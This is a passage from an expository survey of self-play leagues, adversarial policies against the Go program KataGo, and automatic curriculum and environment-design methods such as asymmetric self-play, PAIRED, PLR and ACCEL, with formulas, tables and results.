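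The league favours hard opponents by choosing each past player with probability proportional to $(1-x)^k$, where $x$ is the learner's chance of beating it. With $k=2$, three opponents that the learner beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would get about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games. Plain fictitious play would give them a third each and waste many games on opponents the learner nearly always beats.

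After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players, and the three main agents ranked above 99.8% of people on the game's European server. Their human opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, so they could not study its weaknesses.

Vinyals and colleagues did shorter runs on one map to test the use of human games. They gave a bot that never acts a rating of 0. On that scale, the game's Very Easy bot rated 418 and its Elite bot rated 603.

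| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent stayed below the Very Easy bot. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to what imitation had achieved. Adding the penalty that kept the agent close to human play raised the rating by another 380. The league therefore worked mostly with strategies people had already found. A longer run without human data might have done better, but these results give little reason to think that self-play alone would have learned to play the game well.

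The exploiters helped too. Main agents trained without them reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. A separate measure, in which whole leagues play each other and each uses its best mix of players, rose from 6% to 35% and then 62% with the same additions.

A rating based on average results can barely change when an agent forgets how to beat some of its past versions. In another comparison, plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 from mixing self-play with past opponents. But against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat, the self-play agent won only 46% of games on average over training, compared with about 70% for the agent trained on the mixture.

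### Beating KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat it. The adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

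An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum. The adversary first played an early version from KataGo's training, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest version with increasing amounts of search. The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this by changing when KataGo could pass, and then repeated the attack.

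The second adversary learned a more effective strategy, which is to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture. With 4,096 search simulations per move, more than enough for superhuman play, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million simulations, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

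The adversary otherwise plays poorly, so the results form a cycle: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and human amateurs beat the adversary. This fits poorly with the spinning top account, which predicts fewer cycles among very strong players. It contradicts the version with neat layers, in which no weak strategy ever beats a strong one. Czarnecki and colleagues also have a looser version that compares whole groups of strategies and allows such exceptions. But KataGo is a single policy, so it has no other strategies to cover its weakness.

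People can use the trick without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The team's commentary, *Adversarial policies in Go*, suggests that someone who had played for only a few months might find the move that would have saved KataGo's ring. In the same commentary, KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains that programs of this kind struggle to judge ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare.

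Pelrine could beat KataGo even after giving it a nine-stone head start, but in ordinary play the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start of his own. He won 2–1 in July 2026, with KataGo limited to 20 seconds per move, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). In the second game, Shin used a long standard opening to shrink the contested part of the board and then protected his early lead, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

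### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's training included a small number of games that started from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games with a variation of the same attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, a KataGo network and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program trained with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network.

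| Program attacked | Attack | Simulations per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
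| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which was new, leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo plays as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture.

More search usually helped the defender. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won 27% when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games at 4,096 simulations. A different network design can also help. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a partly transformer-based network that sharply reduced the ring attack's success rate from 70%. Tseng and colleagues note that this network still had trouble with some ring positions.

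These results suggest that defending against a known attack takes little effort, but the defence doesn't work against variations of it. People can barely tell the rings apart, and they defend against all of them in the same way. The defended networks seem to have learned about particular rings instead of the general principle. The KataGo project adopted a stronger network in April 2026, so these win rates describe older versions.

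Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the vulnerability, since a copy of the learner has the same blind spots and gives it no reason to explore them. The vision transformer was vulnerable too, so KataGo's network design is an unlikely cause, but they acknowledge that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. They suggest PSRO as a possible remedy. Their nine-round experiment was a small step in that direction, because each new adversary acted much like one of AlphaStar's main exploiters, but it was not enough to fix the problem. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, so building a large and varied collection of attacks would take a lot of computation.

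Cooperative games have the same problem. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) examined an agent for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses without sabotaging the game. The agent had learned to rely on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and when its partner didn't follow this convention, the two blocked each other's way. More games between copies wouldn't have exposed this weakness, because both copies followed the same convention.

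### The extra work of running a population

A population can find some of these weaknesses automatically, but people have to design it. For AlphaStar, they chose the three roles, the 35–50–15 split of opponents, the 70% threshold for joining the league and the rules for resetting exploiters. They also tested the main agents against separate agents trained to follow particular human strategies, because results within the league could not measure how well the main agents handled strategies the league had never produced. A population also needs more computing power. AlphaStar trained 12 agents at once, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips, and nine of them were there mainly to give the other three better opponents.

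What exploiters find also depends on the goals people set for them. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters with explicit goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's, which only tried to win. KataGo's repairs depended on people even more directly, since its developers wrote the first ring positions by hand from the adversary's games and added more as online players discovered new ones.

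## Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

In self-play, the learner plays against a copy of itself, which keeps the game at the right difficulty without anyone having to measure it. A robot learning to walk over obstacles or a language model learning algebra has no opponent, so researchers need another way to choose its tasks. The usual method scores each candidate task by how much the learner would gain from practising it now, and favours tasks with high scores. Measuring that gain directly would mean training on every task and testing the result, so researchers estimate it with proxies that take less computation.

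### When all the attempts agree

GRPO, the algorithm that strengthens a model's better-than-average attempts at a problem, learns nothing when all the attempts get the same reward. In the notation of *LEEPS* (2026), attempt $j$ has the advantage

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where $R_j$ is its reward (1 or 0), $\bar{R}$ is the group's average and $\operatorname{std}(R)$ is the spread of rewards. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero. With eight independent attempts and a solve rate of $p$, the chance of this is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$.

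| Solve rate | Chance that all eight attempts agree | Average attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 14 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 104 |

The wasted attempts use computing time and can also hold the model back. Many versions of this training include a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a test on 190 maths problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished on these problems, and the penalty dominated the updates.

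### Four scores

The oldest score comes from research on artificial curiosity. It is prediction error, or how badly the learner forecasts what will happen. Learning progress instead measures improvement. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for a task $m$ as

$$LP(m,\pi_i,n) = P(m;\pi_{i+n}) - P(m;\pi_i),$$

where $P$ is performance, $\pi_i$ is the current policy and $\pi_{i+n}$ is the policy after $n$ more choices of what to train on.

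The other two scores need only the current solve rate, $p$. One is $1-p$, except that it is zero when $p = 0$. Absolute Zero uses it to reward the role that writes exercises. The other is $p(1-p)$, often called learnability, which is also the variance of a pass-or-fail reward. *LearnAlign* (2025) explains it as the chance of seeing a correct attempt multiplied by the room left for improvement.

The table below applies all four to invented tasks. Prediction error is the average squared error of a forecaster given each task's solve rate.

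| Task | Solve rate now | Solve rate after practice | Prediction error | Learning progress | $1-p$ | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but learnable | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Half learned | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Guessing a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a pass-or-fail result with success probability $p$, prediction error is the same as $p(1-p)$, because even the best possible forecast has an average squared error of $p(1-p)$. In practice the two differ, since curious agents usually predict what they will see next rather than whether they will succeed. Only learning progress distinguishes the coin toss from the half-learned task. The $1-p$ score is the least suitable for tasks of pure luck, since guessing a number between 1 and 100 scores 0.99.

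A system also has to estimate $p$ from a few attempts, which changes which tasks score highest under $1-p$. With eight attempts, a task with a true solve rate of 0.01 usually has no successes and scores zero. The expected score is $(1-p)-(1-p)^8$, which peaks at a solve rate of about 0.26. With 64 attempts, the peak moves to about 0.06. So when people choose the number of attempts, they partly determine how hard the favoured tasks are.

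For language models, $p(1-p)$ has worked well. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) gave priority to questions with high $p(1-p)$ and reached higher final accuracy than ordinary training across several models and datasets, and could do so in a third of the training steps.

### Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob are two policies that take turns controlling one agent, in a method called asymmetric self-play. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, designed it to produce tasks of suitable difficulty without estimating solve rates. An episode has three steps:

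1. Alice starts in a state $s_0$, acts for a while (opening a door, say, and switching off a light), and then chooses to stop.
2. Bob takes over. In the reverse version, Bob must return everything to $s_0$. In the repeat version, the environment first resets to $s_0$, and Bob must reach the state in which Alice stopped.
3. The episode ends when Bob succeeds or time runs out, and both policies learn from their rewards.

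If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, the rewards are

$$R_B = -\gamma t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\, t_B - t_A),$$

where $\gamma$ only sets the scale. If Bob fails, $t_B$ counts as all the time Alice left unused. Here are four possible episodes with a limit of 30 steps and $\gamma = 1$.

| Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
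| 5 | 12 | 7 | −12 |
| 5 | Fails, counts as 25 | 20 | −25 |
| 12 | Fails, counts as 18 | 6 | −18 |

Alice gets the most reward for a task that she can set quickly but that Bob can't yet do. Her reward falls as she takes longer, so her best choice is the simplest task beyond Bob's current ability. Once Bob can do it as fast as Alice, she gets no reward for it and has to find another.

Alice sets a task by performing it, so nobody has to describe it in writing, and Bob just receives the state to reach. In the repeat version, Alice's actions also prove that the task is possible, but the environment has to be reset before Bob starts. A simulator can do this instantly, while a robot in a kitchen might need a person to tidy up. The reverse version needs no reset, but it requires actions that Bob can undo. If Alice could smash a plate, Bob would fail every time, and Alice could keep collecting the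 reward without Bob learning anything. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore limited the method to environments that can be reset or are nearly reversible. For a car that had to rock its way out of a valley, they used only the repeat version, because rolling back down is much easier than climbing out.

They also showed that, in a small world without randomness, at least one policy can still improve if Bob doesn't know the fastest route between every two states, because Alice could earn a reward by setting a route on which he is slow. The argument assumes that both can search every possible policy, which they can't do in real training. With a simulated swimming worm, Alice mostly set tasks in one direction, since the reward favours the single hardest task over a variety of hard tasks.

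The experiments mixed self-play with practice on a separate target task, which Bob had to perform for an ordinary reward.

| Environment | Target task | Result with self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | Switch on a light, open a door, reach a flag | Much faster than training on the target alone |
| Car in a valley | Climb out | Similar to the best exploration methods; training on the target alone failed |
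| Swimming worm | Eat apples, avoid bombs | Earlier rewards than other methods, similar final score to the best of them |
| StarCraft, no enemies | Build marines | Faster, and a higher final score than a bonus for visiting rare states |

In the maze, Alice began with tasks that changed one object, then moved on to two and then three. When Alice acted at random instead, no task involved more than one. The reported learning speeds are based only on practice on the target task and exclude self-play. In one set of worm experiments, self-play made up 75% of the training steps, so the agent's total experience was four times what it got from the target task.

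### Goals reached some of the time

A generator can also propose goals directly. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach any point in a U-shaped maze. After each round of practice, their system labelled a goal as suitable if the robot had reached it in 10% to 90% of attempts. A neural network then learned to produce more goals like the suitable ones. Two thirds of the next round's goals came from this network and a third from earlier rounds, so that the robot would not forget how to reach them.

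Choosing goals at random did very poorly because the robot could not yet reach most of them. Rewarding the robot for getting closer to the goal also failed, because the robot learned to stay still. With the generator, the goals moved along the maze as the robot improved, though only about 20% of them were suitable at any time. Any lower limit below 25% and upper limit above 75% gave much the same result.

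In the same tests, this method learned faster than an adapted version of asymmetric self-play, even without counting the attempts needed to train Alice. The two teams also disagreed about whether Alice and Bob would keep improving together. According to Sukhbaatar and colleagues, the other team had called asymmetric self-play inherently unstable, but that analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues considered unlikely in practice.

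Florensa and colleagues assume that if the robot can reach a goal at all, some policy can reach it reliably. Without that assumption, a goal that depends on luck could stay between the upper and lower limits on success rate forever. Kanitscheider and Edwards (2022) point out a worse case in *AutoDIME*, where a task-setter that controls the randomness in an environment can add noise until even the best policy succeeds only at the desired rate.

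### Learning progress and the noisy television

Randomness causes even more trouble for curious agents. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) describe a robot that seeks whatever it predicts worst. It might keep running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce. Researchers call this the noisy television problem, after an imagined agent that watches random static forever because it can't predict the next image. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports a test in which agents in a simulated maze could change the channel on a television. The television slowed learning drastically, though some agents eventually found the goal.

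Oudeyer and colleagues rewarded the robot for reducing its prediction error instead. Static never becomes more predictable, so it earns nothing for long. Progress is hard to measure when a robot switches between activities, however. If it stops grasping objects, which it predicts badly, and starts watching a still wall, its error falls even though it has learned nothing. Their system therefore divides situations into regions and compares errors only within a region:

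$$LP = \bar{e}(t-\tau) - \bar{e}(t).$$

Here $\bar{e}(t)$ is the average error over recent experiences in the region, and $\tau$ is typically 15 experiences. A physical robot on a baby's play mat first spent time on situations that were easy to learn, then on harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing.

*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to choosing among fixed tasks. The teacher was a bandit algorithm, which favours options that have recently given high rewards but keeps trying the others. In one experiment, a network had to copy a sequence a given number of times, and the 169 tasks combined lengths and repeats from 1 to 13. Training only on the hardest task failed completely. With the best teacher, the network learned to solve that task about twice as fast as with random choice. That teacher began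 with short sequences and many repeats, then moved to long sequences and few repeats. But teachers using several other progress measures did no better than random choice, and some did much worse. Graves and colleagues called random choice "a surprisingly strong benchmark".

A measure of learning progress can favour tasks with more randomness. One simple measure compares the network's error on an example before and after training on that example. On average, the drop in error equals the true progress plus a term that grows with the task's randomness. Testing on a fresh example from the same task removes this bias but makes the measurements vary more. In experiments, the biased measure gave more consistent gains.

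Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, trained simulated walkers on tracks with stumps of varying height and spacing. Their teacher compares the reward on each new track with the reward on the most similar earlier one:

$$ALP = |r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}|.$$

Because the score uses an absolute value, a track also scores highly when the walker has forgotten how to cross it. The teacher usually picks tracks from high-scoring areas, but picks at random 20% of the time. The table shows the share of test tracks mastered as Portelas and colleagues raised the maximum stump height, which added more impossible tracks to the pool.

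| Teacher | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute learning progress | 39.6% | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| An older method that splits the tracks into regions | 32.1% | 23.2% | 20.5% |
| Random choice | 18.2% | 17.4% | 12.6% |

A hand-designed curriculum did better for walkers with short legs, which could cross few of the tracks, but worse for the other walkers, because they forgot the easier tracks. Scoring tracks by the absolute difference in reward between visits can also make noise look like learning. If a track's reward were a coin toss between 0 and 1, two visits would differ half the time, so the track's average score would be 0.5 even if the walker learned nothing, whereas signed differences would average zero.

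Kanitscheider and Edwards tested which teacher rewards are robust to randomness. Their teacher was itself a reinforcement learner that placed objects in simulated environments, and they compared three rewards for it. The first was the error in the student's forecast of its future reward. The second was the disagreement between two such forecasts from separately trained networks. The third was the disagreement between the student's actions and those of a network trained to imitate it. One environment was a maze where the student had to use a ramp to climb walls and reach a box, and 86% of random layouts were impossible to solve. In a second version of the maze, a coin toss either doubled the episode's reward or set it to zero.

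| Teacher reward | Hide-and-seek runs in which hiders learned to take away the ramp | Ordinary maze | Maze with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | 100% | Worse than random layouts | Set only easy layouts |
| Forecast disagreement | 89% | Better than random layouts | Student learned hard layouts |
| Action disagreement | 36% | Better than random layouts | Student learned hard layouts; some drift back to easy ones |
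| None (random layouts) | 25% | Baseline | Student learned no hard layouts |

Forecast error was a poor guide to difficulty in the coin-toss maze because the student spent the most time next to the box in easy layouts, and every moment there added error that it could not reduce. Two forecasts trained on the same results settle on the average, so their disagreement disappears even though neither can predict the toss. But the forecasts also agree if the student never earns any reward, so the teacher still needs a student that sometimes succeeds.

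*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the problem as still open and proposes another reward based on learning progress. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports a test in a grid where half the cells showed random images. A learner that sought prediction error finished with an error of 7.11 on the predictable cells, compared with 2.94 for an early progress-based method.

### Sorting problems for language models

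Training with GRPO already requires several attempts at each problem, so it provides an estimate of the solve rate without extra sampling. Recent work has mostly used this estimate to filter problems. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) describes several such filters. Before training, POLARIS removes problems that the model solves in all eight attempts, and it later removes those the model solves more than 90% of the time. Another method keeps only problems with solve rates near one half.

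Filtering problems after the model has attempted them still uses compute on the discarded attempts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) instead trains a separate estimator to predict each problem's difficulty and skips unsuitable problems before the model attempts them.

Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Groups Split* that the current solve rate is also a poor guide to which problems will stay useful. Of two problems with the same rate, one may soon become too easy while the other keeps producing mixed results. Their method first trains the model briefly on a small part of the collection and measures how the solve rate of every problem changes. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) similarly multiplies the room left for improvement by the improvement seen early in training. Both methods bring back a form of learning progress, which matters for problems the model can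 get right by luck. A four-option question that the model answers by guessing has a solve rate of 0.25 and so a learnability of 0.19, close to the maximum of 0.25, even if practice never improves its guesses.

*Frontier Learning* (2026) chooses tasks by regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the model's own. It reports higher accuracy than choosing tasks at random or using a competing curriculum.

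### The goals, the test and the target

All these methods choose tasks from a range that people set in advance. Florensa and colleagues defined a goal as a position in the maze and counted it as reached when the robot came within 0.5 units. Portelas and colleagues chose stump height and spacing as the features to vary. Liu and Chen (2026) observe in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* that many automatic curricula rely on an order from easy to hard that already exists in the set of tasks, such as mazes with more and more obstacles. People created that order when they decided what could vary, and the algorithm works out how to move through it.

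The success test can also contain information about the target task. In StarCraft, Bob could rarely reproduce Alice's exact position, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if Bob had at least as many minerals and units of each type. The target task was to build as many units as possible of one of those types, so the test directed practice towards it.

Practice can even make the target task harder to learn. In the maze with the light switch, the light was always off at the start of the target task. When the light was initially off in only 30% of self-play episodes, the reverse version helped, because Bob often had to switch the light back on. The repeat version did poorly, because the light was mostly already on when Bob started. Sukhbaatar and colleagues could make either version work well by changing how often the light was off at the start of self-play episodes.

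## Generating training environments automatically

Most of the task-setters described so far worked inside a world that people had built, but a program can also build the world. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this problem unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. A developer writes an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, the start and the goal in a maze. Each complete setting of the parameters is a level. A teacher algorithm chooses levels, and a student agent trains on them.

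The simplest teacher sets the parameters at random. Another chooses the level on which the student scores lowest, in the hope of making it robust. Dennis and colleagues proposed a teacher that maximises regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the student's own:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi).$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $U_\theta(\pi)$ is the average score of the student's policy $\pi$ on it, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that level. In three example mazes, reaching the goal scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

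| Maze | Best possible score | Student's score | Regret | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible, with the goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable but unsolved | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The random teacher picks each maze a third of the time. The score-minimising teacher is at first equally likely to pick the impossible maze or the unsolved one. Once the student succeeds on the unsolved maze in even one attempt out of ten, this teacher picks only the impossible maze, where no student can learn anything. The regret-maximising teacher picks only the unsolved maze. Learnability, $p(1-p)$, is initially zero for all three mazes and favours the unsolved one only after the student's first successes. So regret can identify a useful maze earlier than learnability can, but calculating it requires the best possible score, which is usually unknown.

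### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues used a second student to estimate the best possible score. In their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the agent they want to train is the protagonist, and the second student is the antagonist. The teacher builds a level, both students attempt it several times, and the program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. If the antagonist scores 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in three attempts and the protagonist scores 0, 0 and 0.3, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Training rewards the teacher and the antagonist for raising this number and the protagonist for lowering it.

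The teacher gets no reward for an impossible maze because both students score 0. If faster solutions score higher, the teacher gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. When the protagonist learns to solve it, the teacher has to find a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if this three-way game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy, meaning one that makes its largest regret on any level as small as possible:

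$$\pi^P \in \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\,\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi).$$

Choosing a policy by its worst score doesn't help in the maze example, because every policy scores 0 on the impossible maze and so has the same worst score. Regret on that maze is also 0 for every policy, since none could do better, so the maze doesn't affect a comparison of policies by their highest regret. If the scores for success and failure are far enough apart, and some single policy can solve every solvable level, then a minimax-regret policy also solves every solvable level.

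The proof assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which nothing guarantees, and that the teacher and antagonist play the best joint response to the protagonist. Without the second assumption, it shows only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which means little if the antagonist is weak. The proof also assumes that a single policy can solve every level, but such a policy may not exist when the protagonist sees only part of the level. For example, if two doors look identical and a trap lies behind the left one in some levels and the right one in others, no policy can always choose correctly.

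After training, the student had to solve mazes designed by people while seeing only a small area in front of it. On a maze called Labyrinth, students trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, those trained with the score-minimising teacher in 10%, and those trained on random levels in none. On another, called Maze, PAIRED students succeeded in 18% and the others in none.

### Replaying and editing levels

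Training a teacher to build mazes is slow because the teacher places dozens of blocks before it gets any reward. Prioritised level replay (PLR) generates levels at random instead of training a teacher. After the student tries a level, PLR scores it by how much the student might still learn from it, and stores the highest-scoring ones in a buffer. It sometimes tries new random levels and otherwise replays stored ones, favouring those with high scores and those it has not replayed for a long time, whose scores may be out of date.

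Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, showed that PLR can have a guarantee like PAIRED's if it scores levels by regret. The new random levels get in the way, because the student also trains on those. Suppose they make up a share $q$ of training and scores range from $B^-$ to $B^+$. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret may then exceed the best achievable by up to

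$$2(B^+ - B^-)\,q.$$

If scores range from 0 to 1 and half of training is on random levels, this equals 1, the whole range, so it guarantees nothing. Jiang and colleagues therefore used random levels only for scoring and trained the student only on replayed ones. In a driving game with copies of 20 Formula One tracks, this version, called robust PLR, beat ordinary PLR despite making half as many updates to the student. In mazes, both versions outperformed PAIRED after fewer than 250 million steps, even though PAIRED had trained for 3 billion.

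PAIRED did even worse in the driving game. Its teacher found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the tracks became simpler as training went on. The estimated regret was high, but only because the two students had different strengths.

When the space of possible levels is large, random generation may rarely produce a good one. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes ACCEL as an extension of robust PLR. ACCEL edits levels the student has just replayed, for instance by moving a wall, and keeps the edited copies with high estimated regret. Over many rounds, these small edits can turn nearly empty rooms into elaborate mazes. ACCEL trains one general student, unlike POET, an earlier evolutionary method that trains a population of specialists.

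### What the usual estimates measure

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the student's own results. The student's network already makes a forecast $V(s_t)$ of its future reward at each step $t$. One common estimate, positive value loss, measures how much better things turned out than the forecast:

$$\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

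$$\text{PVL} = \text{the average of } \max(A_t, 0) \text{ over all steps } t.$$

Each $\delta_k$ is the surprise at one step: the reward received plus the new forecast, minus the old forecast. $A_t$ adds up the surprises from step $t$ to the end of the attempt, with the constants $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ giving less weight to later ones. The maximum discards disappointments. The other common estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, compares the forecasts with $R_{\max}$, the highest score the student has ever had on that level:

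$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\bigl(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\bigr).$$

MaxMC can reverse the correct order of the three mazes. In the unsolved maze, $R_{\max}$ is 0 and the forecasts are close to 0, so the estimate is about 0, although the true regret is 1. In the mastered maze, $R_{\max}$ is 1. If the student can't see how close it is to the goal and its forecasts average only 0.7, the estimate is 0.3, although the true regret is 0.

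In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether such errors occur in practice. They built a simulated robot that steers through obstacles using distance sensors, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but varied so much that mastered levels often scored as highly as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the student's forecasts are poor because it sees so little of its surroundings.

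The paper's summary describes a stronger link between the estimates and success rate than these correlations support. The levels the methods selected for storage are better evidence of that link.

| Levels | Average success rate | Average $p(1-p)$ (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| PLR's buffer, using PVL | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| PLR's buffer, using MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL's buffer, using MaxMC | 0.97 | 0.01 |
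| Chosen by learnability | 0.59 | 0.22 |

Learnability is close to zero in the random sample, so the student must have solved nearly every level either almost always or almost never. PLR and ACCEL seem to have removed many of the levels the student never solved, including impossible ones, but they filled their buffers with levels it had already mastered.

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability, measures the student's success rate $p$ on each level directly. For the robot, it tests the student on 5,000 random levels, trains it for 50 updates on the 100 with the highest $p(1-p)$, then repeats the process. To compare methods, they generated 10,000 solvable levels and retested each student on the ones where it had done worst. Students trained with Sampling for Learnability did best on these hard levels. Averaged over all 10,000, the methods were about equal for a single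 robot, because most levels were easy.

Another experiment suggests that regret itself is a sound target. When Rutherford and colleagues sampled only solvable levels and scored them by $1-p$, which is then close to true regret, the student did as well as it did with learnability scores. The same score did badly when they included impossible levels, because it favoured them. So a regret-based teacher must distinguish impossible levels from those the student hasn't yet learned to solve.

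Learnability avoids this problem because it uses neither. However, the extra attempts it requires are practical only in a fast simulator, and $p(1-p)$ applies only to tasks that end in success or failure.

### Newer estimates of regret

Later work has tried to repair the estimates. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, start from ACCEL and train a second network to predict what the student will see after each action. They add this network's average error, with a weight $\alpha$, to positive value loss:

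$$\widehat{\text{Regret}} = \text{PVL} + \alpha \cdot \text{prediction error}.$$

TRACED also gives a level credit when training on it helps the student with other levels. After the student trains on a level, the program measures the average fall in estimated regret on the levels the student replays next. It adds this average, called co-learnability, to the level's score.

On 12 kinds of maze not used in training, TRACED solved 22% more on average than ACCEL after the same number of updates, and took 6% longer to train. It succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% without the prediction error and 50% without co-learnability. On much larger mazes (51 squares across), it solved 27%, while ACCEL solved 20% after twice as many updates. This 7-point difference is small compared with the variation between runs, which was more than 20 points for both methods.

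Curious agents that seek out prediction error can get stuck in front of a noisy television, because they never learn to predict random images. Similarly, a level with random events would keep a high prediction-error score however long the student practised on it, and an impossible level with unfamiliar scenery might too. Movement in these mazes is predictable, so the maze results can't show how much this problem matters.

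In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) worked on mazes with a locked door and a key. In most random mazes, the student can walk round the door and ignore the key. It learns to use the key from the few, much harder mazes in which the door blocks the only path.

Their estimate, maximised negative advantage, rises when things go worse than the student expected. Let $y_k$ be the reward collected in the $k$ steps after time $t$ plus the forecast at the end of them. The basic quantity is

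$$\hat{G}^{(n)}_t = \max(y_0, y_1, \ldots, y_n) - y_n.$$

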